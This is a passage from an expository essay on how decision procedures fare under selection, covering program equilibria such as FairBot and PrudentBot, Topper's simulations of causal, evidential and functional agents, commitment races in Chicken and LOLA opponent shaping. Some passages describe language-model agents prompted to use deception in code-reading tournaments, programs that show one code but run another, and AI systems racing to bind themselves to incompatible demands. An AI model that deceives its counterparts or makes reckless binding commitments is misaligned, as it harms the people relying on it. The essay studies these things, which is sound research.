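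Suppose the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for cheating and 0 for being cheated. Tennenholtz's program compares the two players' source code, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. Two copies earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

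Players can cooperate this way using ordinary causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent that expected the other player to submit Tennenholtz's program would submit it too, because submitting the same text causes the other program to cooperate. The submitted program is then a precommitted agent.

Many other outcomes are program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could still earn if the others did their best to hurt it. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, giving the first an average payoff of 1.5 and the second 4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible between programs, but not that selection would lead to it.

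### Copy-matching programs

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can spread among defectors. It earns 1 against a defector, the same as defectors earn against each other, and 3 against a copy. This resembles Robson's secret handshake, but a mimic cannot give the signal and then defect, because the signal is the entire program.

Any change to a program's text ends cooperation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of adding a comment, which doesn't change what the program does but makes the original defect against the edited copy. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. If ten versions are equally common and pair at random, their average payoff is only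 1.2.

A version with share s of the population earns 1 + 2s, so the most common version outgrows the others regardless of its merits. An improved version starts out rare and earns about 1 while the original earns nearly 3, so selection removes the improved version.

### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for the proof in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for reasoning about arithmetic that can also be used to reason about programs. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

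Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection seems as consistent with that rule as mutual cooperation.

1. The code of the two programs implies that if P has a proof, P is true, since each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate.
2. Logicians know how to construct a statement L that means "if L has a proof, then P is true".
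3. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of P, and by step 1, P is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if L has a proof, then P is true. This is what L says, so L now has a proof.
5. By step 3 again, P is true. All of this reasoning can take place inside the formal system, so it amounts to a proof of P, and both FairBots cooperate.

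Steps 2 to 5 prove Löb's theorem (1955): for any statement P, if a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", the system can prove P.

A program's default action matters a great deal. Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent defects will defect against each other, even though such a program looks more trusting than FairBot. The argument is the same, with "both defect" as P. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of both results for programs that search only for proofs up to a set length. It also proves that when FairBot meets the trusting program, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates.

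FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, so an improved version can still cooperate with older ones, whereas copy-matchers would defect against an improved version. However, FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and also defects against unconditional defectors. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

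The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system. To prove that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails. A system that contained a contradiction could prove anything, so the stronger system includes the assumption that FairBot's system is consistent.

### The four programs in one population

The table gives the row program's payoff.

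| Program | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

FairBot behaves here like Danielson's conditional cooperator, and PrudentBot like his reciprocal cooperator. As in his tournaments, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of conditional ones, and defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population.

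The invasion then removes the defectors' own advantage. Let c, d and f be the shares of unconditional cooperators, defectors and FairBots. FairBots earn 2(f − c) more than defectors, so defectors gain on them only while unconditional cooperators outnumber FairBots. But FairBots also earn d more than unconditional cooperators, because they defect against defectors. Suppose drift has brought unconditional cooperators to 80% when defectors arrive.

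| Generations since defectors arrived | Unconditional cooperators | FairBots | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 58% | 18% | 25% |
| 17 | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 22 | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| 25 | 2% | 94% | 4% |

The average payoff falls from about 3 to 1.3 before FairBots recover. Defectors then die out, leaving a population of about 98% FairBots, in which drift can begin again. If drift eliminates the last FairBot before any defectors arrive, defectors take over permanently once they do.

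PrudentBots make this drift much less likely, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators do. If 1% of the population are PrudentBots, unconditional cooperators earn 0.03 less than FairBots. This difference is easily enough for selection to outweigh drift in a population of 10,000. PrudentBots also earn 5 from each unconditional cooperator they meet, so they multiply when unconditional cooperators appear.

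PrudentBot adds a step to the indirect invasion but doesn't rule it out. Once no unconditional cooperators are left, the shares of PrudentBots and FairBots drift, and PrudentBots can disappear by chance. Unconditional cooperators can then spread, and defectors can invade.

Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics on eight programs, including unconditional cooperators, defectors and a FairBot with a limit on proof length, but not PrudentBot. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one, and unconditional cooperators survived alongside it in 962. With these payoffs, a mixture of the two resists defectors as long as unconditional cooperators make up no more than two thirds of it. Since the replicator dynamics leave out drift, these runs are good evidence that cooperation can arise among code readers but little evidence of how long it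 would last.

Readable code also makes programs vulnerable to arbitrary discrimination. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one. The troll that singles out FairBot cooperates with defectors, so defectors earn more from it than FairBots do. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. Barasz and colleagues had already noted that no program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program's code.

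### What a proof costs

These results assume that searching for a proof doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. Suppose instead that it lowers a FairBot's payoff by 0.1 per meeting. Unconditional cooperators then earn more than FairBots whenever defectors make up less than 10% of the population, so they spread by selection and don't need drift. Defectors then invade, and FairBots can recover only if enough of them are left. In a population with only FairBots and defectors, where f is the share of FairBots, a FairBot earns 0.9 + 2f and a defector earns 1, so FairBots die out if their share is below 5%.

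PrudentBot may also fail to cooperate when proof searches are limited. Barasz and colleagues proved their results for unlimited searches and expected them to hold for limited ones with suitable settings. Duclaux and colleagues found that if all programs have the same limit, PrudentBot's behaviour towards FairBot and its own copies depends on an open question in logic: how long a proof must be to show that another search has failed. If such proofs are too long to find, PrudentBot defects against both. Its row in the payoff table would then match the defector's, and it would protect no other program. A higher limit for its second search might solve this, but PrudentBot would then need even more computation.

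Programs can also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. If both programs simply simulate each other, they never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. If the probability is 5%, this takes about 20 levels on average.

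Defectors can exploit the program slightly because it cooperates unconditionally 5% of the time. It earns 0.95 against a defector, so it needs a share of about 3% before it can spread among defectors, whereas FairBots that lose nothing against defectors can spread from any share. With three players, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the process might never end.

### Agents that see only how similar they are

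Neural networks can rarely read each other in full, since one network would have to take as input another at least as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) instead give agents only a single noisy number that measures how much their policies differ.

In one of their examples, cooperating gives the partner 3 and defecting gives the agent 1. Each agent has a threshold and sees a number, which is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and earn 3. An agent that lowers its threshold to 0.9 cooperates 80% of the time, but its partner then cooperates only 90% of the time. The agent gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from its partner's, so it earns 2.9.

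Full cooperation therefore resists mutants, but so does partial cooperation. If everyone has a threshold of 0.4, they cooperate 40% of the time and earn 1.8. A rare mutant with a threshold of 0.3 earns 1.7, and one with 0.5 earns 1.5. Selection preserves the level of cooperation the population already has, much as it preserves the most common version of a copy-matching program.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a single number, if it measures difference suitably, can sustain every outcome that is better for each player than what the others could force on it. They also tested whether neural networks would learn to cooperate this way. Pairs of networks played a more complex dilemma, in which mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5, and took turns learning the best reply to each other. In 26 runs without preparation, the networks generally ended up defecting and averaged −5.26.

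In another 28 runs, the networks first trained to do well against copies of themselves and against random networks. In 26 of them, the pair remained partly cooperative, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77. The initial training matters because cooperating with similar agents brings no benefit until the partner does it too. Gauthier's constrained maximisers have the same difficulty when they are rare.

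Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs could learn about their opponents from signals. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing a program it would cooperate with. When the signals reflected how similarly programs behaved, every simulated population reached full cooperation if the signals removed at least 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. Below that threshold, populations ended in defection, apart from a narrow range in which they cycled. The threshold was 57% when the signals reflected how similar the programs' code looked.

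### Tournaments of programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponents' code. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. The programs played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

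Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over the population from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the model could adapt to what earlier programs had done. The results therefore reflect learning between rounds as well as code reading.

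Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked models to predict from the code of 239 strategies whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model they tested, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. This accuracy is impressive, but an agent that misjudges one program in eight can be cheated, whereas FairBot is safe because it relies on proof.

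In other tournaments, programs meet repeatedly and can respond to past moves. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, turned them into programs and had them play 1,000-round matches, with selection favouring the higher scorers. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends this work to newer models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, aggressive agents took over in up to 77% of runs that began with unequal shares. Cooperative agents took over in 70% of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini under one type of prompt. The model's developer was the best predictor of the outcome, so "language models" may be too broad a category for predicting what selection will favour.

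### Hidden changes and refusals to be read

All these programs depend on the code they read being the code that runs. A program that displays FairBot's text but runs a defector's earns 5 from every FairBot, just as a green-beard mimic benefits from altruists without helping them. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

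Tennenholtz avoids the problem by having one computer run all the programs. Agents on separate machines would need a substitute, such as a third party they all trust. Testing an opponent's behaviour helps only if the opponent cannot tell the test from the real interaction.

An agent may also refuse to show its code. FairBot can prove nothing about such an agent and defects, so an agent that refuses among FairBots earns 1, while they earn 3 with each other. Refusing is worthwhile only if being read would lower the agent's payoff by more than 2. That could happen in a negotiation if the code revealed the highest price its owner would accept. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* addresses this with programs that make their commitments and the release of private information conditional. But if everyone else refuses to be read, the first agent to publish its code reveals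 its secrets and the others still defect.

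## Populations of causal, evidential, functional and precommitted agents

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still have a rough idea of what kind of agent they face. Topper simulated populations under this assumption, with decision procedures competing in three games: a prisoner's dilemma, the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and a guessing contest. In each generation, agents play 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of the agents, removes 1% and gives 0.1% a new type at random. High earners are more likely to be copied, and low earners are more likely to be removed.

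### The prisoner's dilemma with a noisy signal

In Topper's dilemma, each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population contains FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors represent CDT agents, because those defect whatever their partner is like.

Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its partner's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the two wrong types at random. When all three types are equally common, FDT agents cooperate only if the signal reads "FDT".

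| Agent | Against defector | Against cooperator | Against FDT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors against the other two types, because a wrong signal sometimes leads them to cooperate. Their whole advantage comes from encounters with each other, in which they earn 2.4 more than a defector would. They took over the population within 750 generations.

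A weak enough signal removes this advantage. Let p be the signal's accuracy and t the chance that a partner whose signal reads "FDT" really is an FDT agent. Suppose the unconditional cooperators have already died out. If FDT agents cooperate on that signal, the partner cooperates with probability pt, so cooperating is worth 1 + 6pt on average. Defecting is worth 4, because any FDT partner would follow the same rule and defect too. FDT agents therefore cooperate only if pt is above one half. When they and the defectors are equally common, t is 2p/(1 + p), so p must be above about 0.64. This threshold agrees with Topper's runs, in which FDT had no advantage at an accuracy of 0.6 or below and took over at about 0.65.

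This condition does not depend on the payoff for cheating, but it is very sensitive to the other payoffs. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 5 instead of 7, pt would have to exceed three quarters. Topper drew the payoffs at random in six further runs and reports that FDT generalised well.

FDT had more trouble when CDT agents started with a large majority. It still won if there was mutation, but without mutation the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. When FDT agents are rare, a signal that reads "FDT" is probably a mistake, so FDT agents defect on every signal. They then act exactly like CDT agents and earn the same, so selection favors neither type. Mutation moves the two types towards equal shares because most of the agents it converts come from the majority. Once there are enough FDT agents to make cooperation worthwhile, selection increases their share.

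Topper reports that cooperation began when the two types were about equally common, but the formula above gives a threshold of only 6.5% for a 90% accurate signal. Either those runs used a weaker signal or the program differs from its description. The explanation for the deadlock holds in both cases, but the runs are poor evidence of how many FDT agents are needed to end it.

### Transparent boxes and a guessing contest

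In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, agents face a predictor instead of each other. Let H be the large prize, L the small one and p the predictor's accuracy. An agent that would leave the small prize behind on seeing both boxes full earns H if the predictor foresees this, and otherwise finds one box empty and takes L. Its average payoff is

pH + (1 − p)L.

An agent that would take both boxes earns L if the predictor foresees it and H + L if not, for an average of

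pL + (1 − p)(H + L).

One-boxing pays more if the predictor's accuracy p is above H/(2H − L). With Topper's prizes of H = 10,000 and L = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.53. The predictor in the main run was 99% accurate, so FDT agents averaged 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT took over quickly. Even a population that started with only CDT agents reached the same result within 200 generations, once mutation had produced the first FDT agents.

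Topper then drew the prizes and the accuracy at random. FDT quickly took over in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 0.689. In the other runs, the predictor may have been too inaccurate, given the prizes, to make one-boxing worthwhile. By the formula, if the small prize is 90% of the large one, one-boxing is the better choice only when the predictor is right at least 91% of the time. Below that, FDT agents also take both boxes, and the two types earn the same.

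In the guessing contest, each agent picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two thirds of the population's average guess. Its payoff is 1 divided by its error, capped at 1,000. Some agents guess at random. FDT agents assume that all other FDT agents will guess as they do. Topper's CDT agents predict the guesses of the random and FDT agents but ignore the other CDT agents. When the three types are equally common, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average.

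The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, whether the types started with equal shares or CDT started with 80%. Once the random guessers are gone, both remaining types guess 0 and earn the same. Mutation keeps bringing back a few random guessers, which gives FDT agents an advantage. But it also converts more FDT agents than CDT agents, because there are more FDT agents to convert, and the two effects balance when FDT's share is about 78%.

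We can learn little about CDT from this mixture, because CDT does not require agents to ignore part of the population. If CDT agents predicted each other's guesses too, both types would guess 20 in the first round and earn the same. Topper concedes that the model of CDT is "perhaps rather shallow" but expects any causal model of other CDT agents to be imperfect. But in a population of 10,000, a single guess hardly affects the average, so an agent can treat its guess as independent of the others and still get the answer right.

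### Forgers and missing competitors

No type in these simulations can forge a signal. If some defectors could send the FDT signal as reliably as FDT agents do, they would earn 9.4 from an FDT agent, while FDT agents earn 6.7 from each other. In a population with only these two types, forgers would always earn 2.7 more than FDT agents, so they would spread.

The green-beard bearers went on helping until they had almost disappeared, but Topper's FDT agents stop cooperating sooner. They know how common each type is, and once their own share falls to five ninths (about 56%), they can no longer trust a partner with the right signal enough to cooperate. From then on nobody cooperates, everyone earns 4, and the FDT agents survive.

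Topper also leaves out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity. In the dilemma, EDT agents that recognised each other as well as FDT agents do would have cooperated under the same conditions and earned the same. Selection could then have favoured one over the other only in the transparent-box game, where EDT agents take both boxes. The dilemma results are therefore evidence for recognising and cooperating with one's own kind, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers do, and not for FDT in particular.

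A further limitation is that an agent in the dilemma or the transparent-box game can only gain from being easy to predict. Being predictable is harmful in Death in Damascus, a philosophical puzzle in which Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will be in and waits there. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) analyses a version in which surviving is worth 10 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo subtracts 1 from the payoff. If Death is 99% accurate, a traveller who always stays averages 0.1 and one who always flees averages −0.9. A traveller who tosses a coin that Death cannot foresee averages 4.5. Coin tossers would therefore come to dominate a population that often faced this problem.

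### Can success rank decision theories?

Some philosophers think that a rational procedure should be one whose users tend to succeed. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) defends this view by comparing decision theory to drug testing, where a researcher changes one thing, holds everything unrelated to it constant, and sees what happens. In Newcomb's problem, changing only the act leaves the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes yields an extra 1,000 dollars. Changing the whole decision theory changes the prediction too, and theories that recommend taking one box do far better. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers can agree about causes and still disagree about what to test.

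Selection tests decision procedures because offspring inherit them. But it does not meet Greene's conditions for a fair test, which are that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and that their rewards do not depend on which theory they use. Selection also acts on unfair rewards, as in the case of the alphabetical choosers, and penalises procedures that are slow or hard to run.

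The two standards also diverge when the prediction is made before the agent is born. Greene argues that no theory the agent could adopt would then affect the prediction, so an experiment would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. But evolution acts on what produces agents. If a predictor read the parents' genes and filled the boxes for their unborn child, families of one-boxers would still end up richer.

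Greene raises a difficulty for precommitted agents too. Someone who first hears about the prediction when the boxes are already on the table has had no chance to commit. Suppose that in Topper's transparent game, precommitted agents get no warning in one case out of ten, and take both boxes in those cases. They then average about 9,030, compared with 9,910 for FDT agents. An agent that inherits its policy needs no warning, but it is unlikely to inherit one for a problem its ancestors never faced.

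Greene suspects that no theory is best in every fair test. If so, a win in simulations like Topper's can rank procedures only for a given mixture of problems, and a different mixture may change the ranking.

### Fitness in a mixture of encounters

Suppose that agents face three kinds of encounter:

- **Copies.** The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. EDT and FDT agents cooperate and earn 3, while CDT agents defect and earn 1.
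- **Strangers.** The agent plays the same game against someone who chooses on unrelated grounds. All three procedures defect and earn the same.
- **Symptoms.** The agent faces the smoking problem, in which smoking is a sign of illness but not a cause, and its pleasure is worth 1. CDT and FDT agents smoke, while EDT agents abstain and are ill just as often.

An FDT agent also has to work out which other processes run or predict its decision function. Suppose this extra work lowers its average payoff by 0.1.

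Let a be the share of encounters with copies and c the share of symptom cases. Compared with an agent that always defects and never smokes, the average gain is c for a CDT agent, 2a for an EDT agent, and 2a + c − 0.1 for an FDT agent.

| Copies | Strangers | Symptoms | CDT | EDT | FDT | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | FDT |
| 2% | 78% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.14 | CDT |
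| 20% | 78% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 | EDT |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | CDT and EDT |

FDT does best only if copies and symptom cases are both common enough to offset the payoff it loses to extra reasoning, which here means that 2a and c must both exceed 0.1. Without that loss, FDT would never fall behind, but it would tie with CDT in a world without copies and with EDT in a world without symptom cases. An agent that committed itself before the copying could gain 2a + c, minus any payoff it lost by committing.

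These calculations assume that agents meet copies of themselves equally often however common their procedure is, as they might if offspring settled near their parents. If agents met at random, those using a rare procedure would hardly ever meet each other, and FDT could fail to spread, as it did in Topper's CDT-majority runs.

### What the tickle defence does to EDT's score

EDT's loss in the symptom cases depends on how well its agents know themselves. Eells and Jeffrey's argument about self-knowledge, known as the tickle defence, applies here too. In Khan's version, an agent that knows a full description T of its beliefs and desires should find that

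P(illness | smoking, T) = P(illness | T).

It therefore smokes.

Topper's figures for the smoking problem show how much self-knowledge this takes. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the chance of cancer is 80% with the gene and 20% without it. Cancer counts as −100 and smoking as +5. An EDT agent using these figures values smoking at −60 and abstaining at −26, so it abstains. If the agent notices a craving and knows that 75% of people with this craving have the gene, whether or not they smoke, abstaining is worth −65 and smoking is still worth −60, so it smokes. Partial self-knowledge is enough if, given what the agent knows, smoking raises the probability of the gene by less than about 8 percentage points. Without any self-knowledge, smoking raises it by 65 points.

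The defence can also remove EDT's advantage with copies. Richard Jeffrey argued that, in a dilemma between similar agents, an agent about to act already knows nearly as much about its partner's choice as it will know after acting. Its act is then hardly any evidence about that choice, so an EDT agent with this much self-knowledge defects.

In the first row of the table above, EDT gains 0.40. If its agents recognise their cravings but still treat their choices as evidence about their copies, it gains 0.60 and overtakes FDT. If self-knowledge also stops them from treating their choices as evidence about their copies, it gains only 0.20, the same as CDT. The tickle defence can therefore raise or lower EDT's fitness, and defenders who use it to answer the smoking problem need a reason why it should not also apply to copies.

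David Lewis objected that the defence works only for fully rational agents. Someone may be unable to tell how strong their desires are until they act, or something other than beliefs and desires may influence their choice. Huttegger replies that we should compare decision theories in their best versions, not as imperfect agents carry them out. That is a fair reply about rationality, but selection acts on actual agents. An EDT agent that misreads its own motives forgoes the pleasure of smoking, even if an ideal version of it would smoke.

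Even ideal self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT. Khan extends Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent that deliberates carefully ends up fleeing with a probability of about 47%. If self-knowledge accumulates in one plausible way, an EDT agent instead becomes certain that it will stay or certain that it will flee, depending on its initial beliefs, unless those beliefs leave it exactly indifferent.

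### Commitment in Chicken

In the encounters so far, a commitment helps an agent by making it cooperate, but in Chicken it helps by forcing the other player to give way. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they earn 3 each. If only one swerves, the one who swerves earns 1 and the other earns 4. If neither swerves, both earn 0.

Suppose some drivers have visibly committed themselves to going straight, for example by removing the steering wheel. The others are best-responders, who choose the action with the highest expected payoff given what they see, so they swerve when they meet a committed driver. When two best-responders meet, they play the mixed equilibrium. If a partner swerves with probability y, the expected payoff is 1 + 2y for swerving and 4y for going straight. These are equal when y is one half, so each driver swerves half the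 time and gets an average payoff of 2.

Let x be the share of committed drivers. Their average payoff is 4(1 − x), since they earn 4 from best-responders and nothing from each other. Best-responders average x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x.

| Committed share (x) | Committed driver's payoff | Best-responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nearly 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| one third | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| two thirds | 1.33 | 1.33 |
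| 90% | 0.40 | 1.10 |

Committed drivers spread when they make up less than two thirds of the population and decline when they make up more, so selection keeps their share at two thirds. Everyone is then worse off than before anyone committed. The average payoff has fallen from 2 to 1.33, and the share of meetings that end in a crash has risen from 25% to 47%.

In most of those crashes, two committed drivers meet, and either would have done better by swerving. This can happen because types are visible. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, discuss other examples in which evolution leads to an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium because players respond to a partner's type. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) shows that agents that choose the best reply to the previous period's population need not drive out agents that inherit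 a dominated strategy.

The advantage disappears if nobody can see the commitments, because uncommitted drivers then respond only to how often drivers in general go straight. As long as no more than half are committed, the others can adjust so that half of all drivers swerve, and both types earn 2. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) studies a similar population in the Hawk-Dove game, with pure Hawks, pure Doves and players of the mixed equilibrium. It finds that under certain conditions, chance effects can produce long-lasting mixtures of types.

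The best-responders could be CDT, EDT or FDT agents, since all three swerve when they face a driver who will go straight regardless. Two copies that must make the same choice do best if both swerve, so FDT agents that recognise each other can earn 3 from each other instead of 2. The stable share of committed drivers then falls from two thirds to one half.

### Racing to commit first

Now suppose that drivers can choose when to commit, and that anyone who sees an earlier commitment gives way. If all drivers commit at the same moment, they all crash and earn nothing. A mutant that commits slightly earlier earns 4 from each of them. Selection therefore favours earlier and earlier commitment, until drivers commit before they can learn anything about their partners, which leaves them no time to give way to another committed driver.

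Writers on advanced AI call this a commitment race, and worry that AI systems could bind themselves to incompatible demands before thinking them through. Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, finds a similar tendency when agents evolve biases towards one action and partners can detect those biases with a little noise. In Hawk-Dove games, which have the same structure as Chicken, the evolution of these biases then resembles an "arms race".

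A waiting period could prevent some of the crashes. If two committed drivers who meet can both withdraw their commitments and play the mixed equilibrium, each earns 2 instead of 0. Committed drivers then average 4 − 2x, twice what best-responders earn, so everyone ends up committed and the average payoff returns to 2. This works only if neither driver can bypass the waiting period.

Another idea is to avoid finding out what the other side has done. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. A later update reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and limits the claim to preventing a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Ignorance alone is not enough, since two drivers in a game of Chicken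 who both commit to going straight without looking will crash.

Agents can also refuse to give way. Suppose a bully predicts how its partner would respond and commits to going straight only if the partner would swerve. A CDT agent swerves once the commitment is in place, so the bully commits and the CDT agent earns 1. An FDT agent takes into account that its response affects the prediction, so it would go straight even if the bully committed. The bully therefore doesn't commit, and both can play the mixed equilibrium and earn 2. Refusing works because the bully predicts the response before committing, but it causes a crash against a driver who has already committed without making a prediction.

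A population of refusers can keep out even blind committers, but not reliably. Suppose that refusers go straight whenever they see a commitment and otherwise play the mixed equilibrium. A rare committed driver earns 0 against each refuser and 4 against each best-responder, while everyone else earns about 2, so committed drivers can invade only if best-responders make up more than half the population. Neutral drift can bring best-responders above one half, because they and refusers earn the same until a committed driver appears. Once committed drivers have arrived, selection works against the refusers, who earn 0 against them, while best-responders earn 1 by swerving.

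## Learners that shape other learners, from 2018

A committed driver in Chicken gains because the other driver sees the commitment and gives way. When two agents meet many times and learn from the results, an agent can also gain by influencing what its partner learns. Machine-learning researchers call this opponent shaping. A naive learner instead treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment.

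### Why naive learners end up defecting

Suppose two learners play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did in the previous round. Cooperating lowers a learner's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Let k be the partner's responsiveness, meaning its chance of cooperating after the learner cooperates minus its chance after the learner defects. Each extra act of cooperation brings the learner 2k on average in return, so it raises the learner's total payoff only if k is above one half.

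If the partner's two probabilities of cooperating start out random, k is above one half only one time in eight. Otherwise the agent earns more by cooperating less, so a naive learner gradually cooperates less. It also becomes less responsive, which gives its partner less reason to cooperate, and soon neither agent has any reason to cooperate.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran 50 pairs of naive learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. The learners averaged −1.98, almost complete defection. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found a similar result with learners that try small random changes and keep those that raise their own payoff. Only about 6% of 100,000 pairs ended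 in mutual cooperation.

### LOLA's update rule

At a conference in 2018, Foerster and colleagues presented an alternative called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies. In this game each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. V₁ and V₂ are the agents' expected payoffs, and ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest. If agent 1 is naive, it changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is the step size.

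A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it will get after agent 2 has taken one naive learning step, η∇₂V₂. It changes θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

- The first term is the naive learner's step.
- ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's payoff would change if agent 2's policy changed.
- ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change what agent 2 learns. This is the part that passes through the opponent's learning step.
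- η is the size of the step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

Suppose, for example, that agent 2 currently cooperates in half of all rounds and agent 1's responsiveness is 0.2. If agent 1 becomes more responsive, it returns more of agent 2's cooperation, which lowers its own payoff at a rate of 0.5. A naive learner considers only this effect, so it becomes less responsive. But agent 2's gain from cooperating is 2k − 1, where k is now agent 1's responsiveness, so the gain rises at a rate of 2 as k increases. More cooperation from agent 2 is worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 to agent 1. The whole sum is −0.5 + η × 1.8 × 2, or 3.1 if η is 1, so a LOLA agent becomes more responsive. If η is below about 0.14, the sum is negative and the LOLA agent becomes less responsive, as a naive learner does.

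Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most of them learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Foerster and colleagues also tried neural networks in the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coins counts as defection. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own. The share fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour.

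LOLA agents assume that their partner is naive, but this is false when two of them meet. *COLA* (2022) calls them "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. In Chicken, a LOLA agent goes straight to teach its partner to swerve, so two of them can crash. In a version where a crash gives each driver −100, two LOLA agents averaged about −86.

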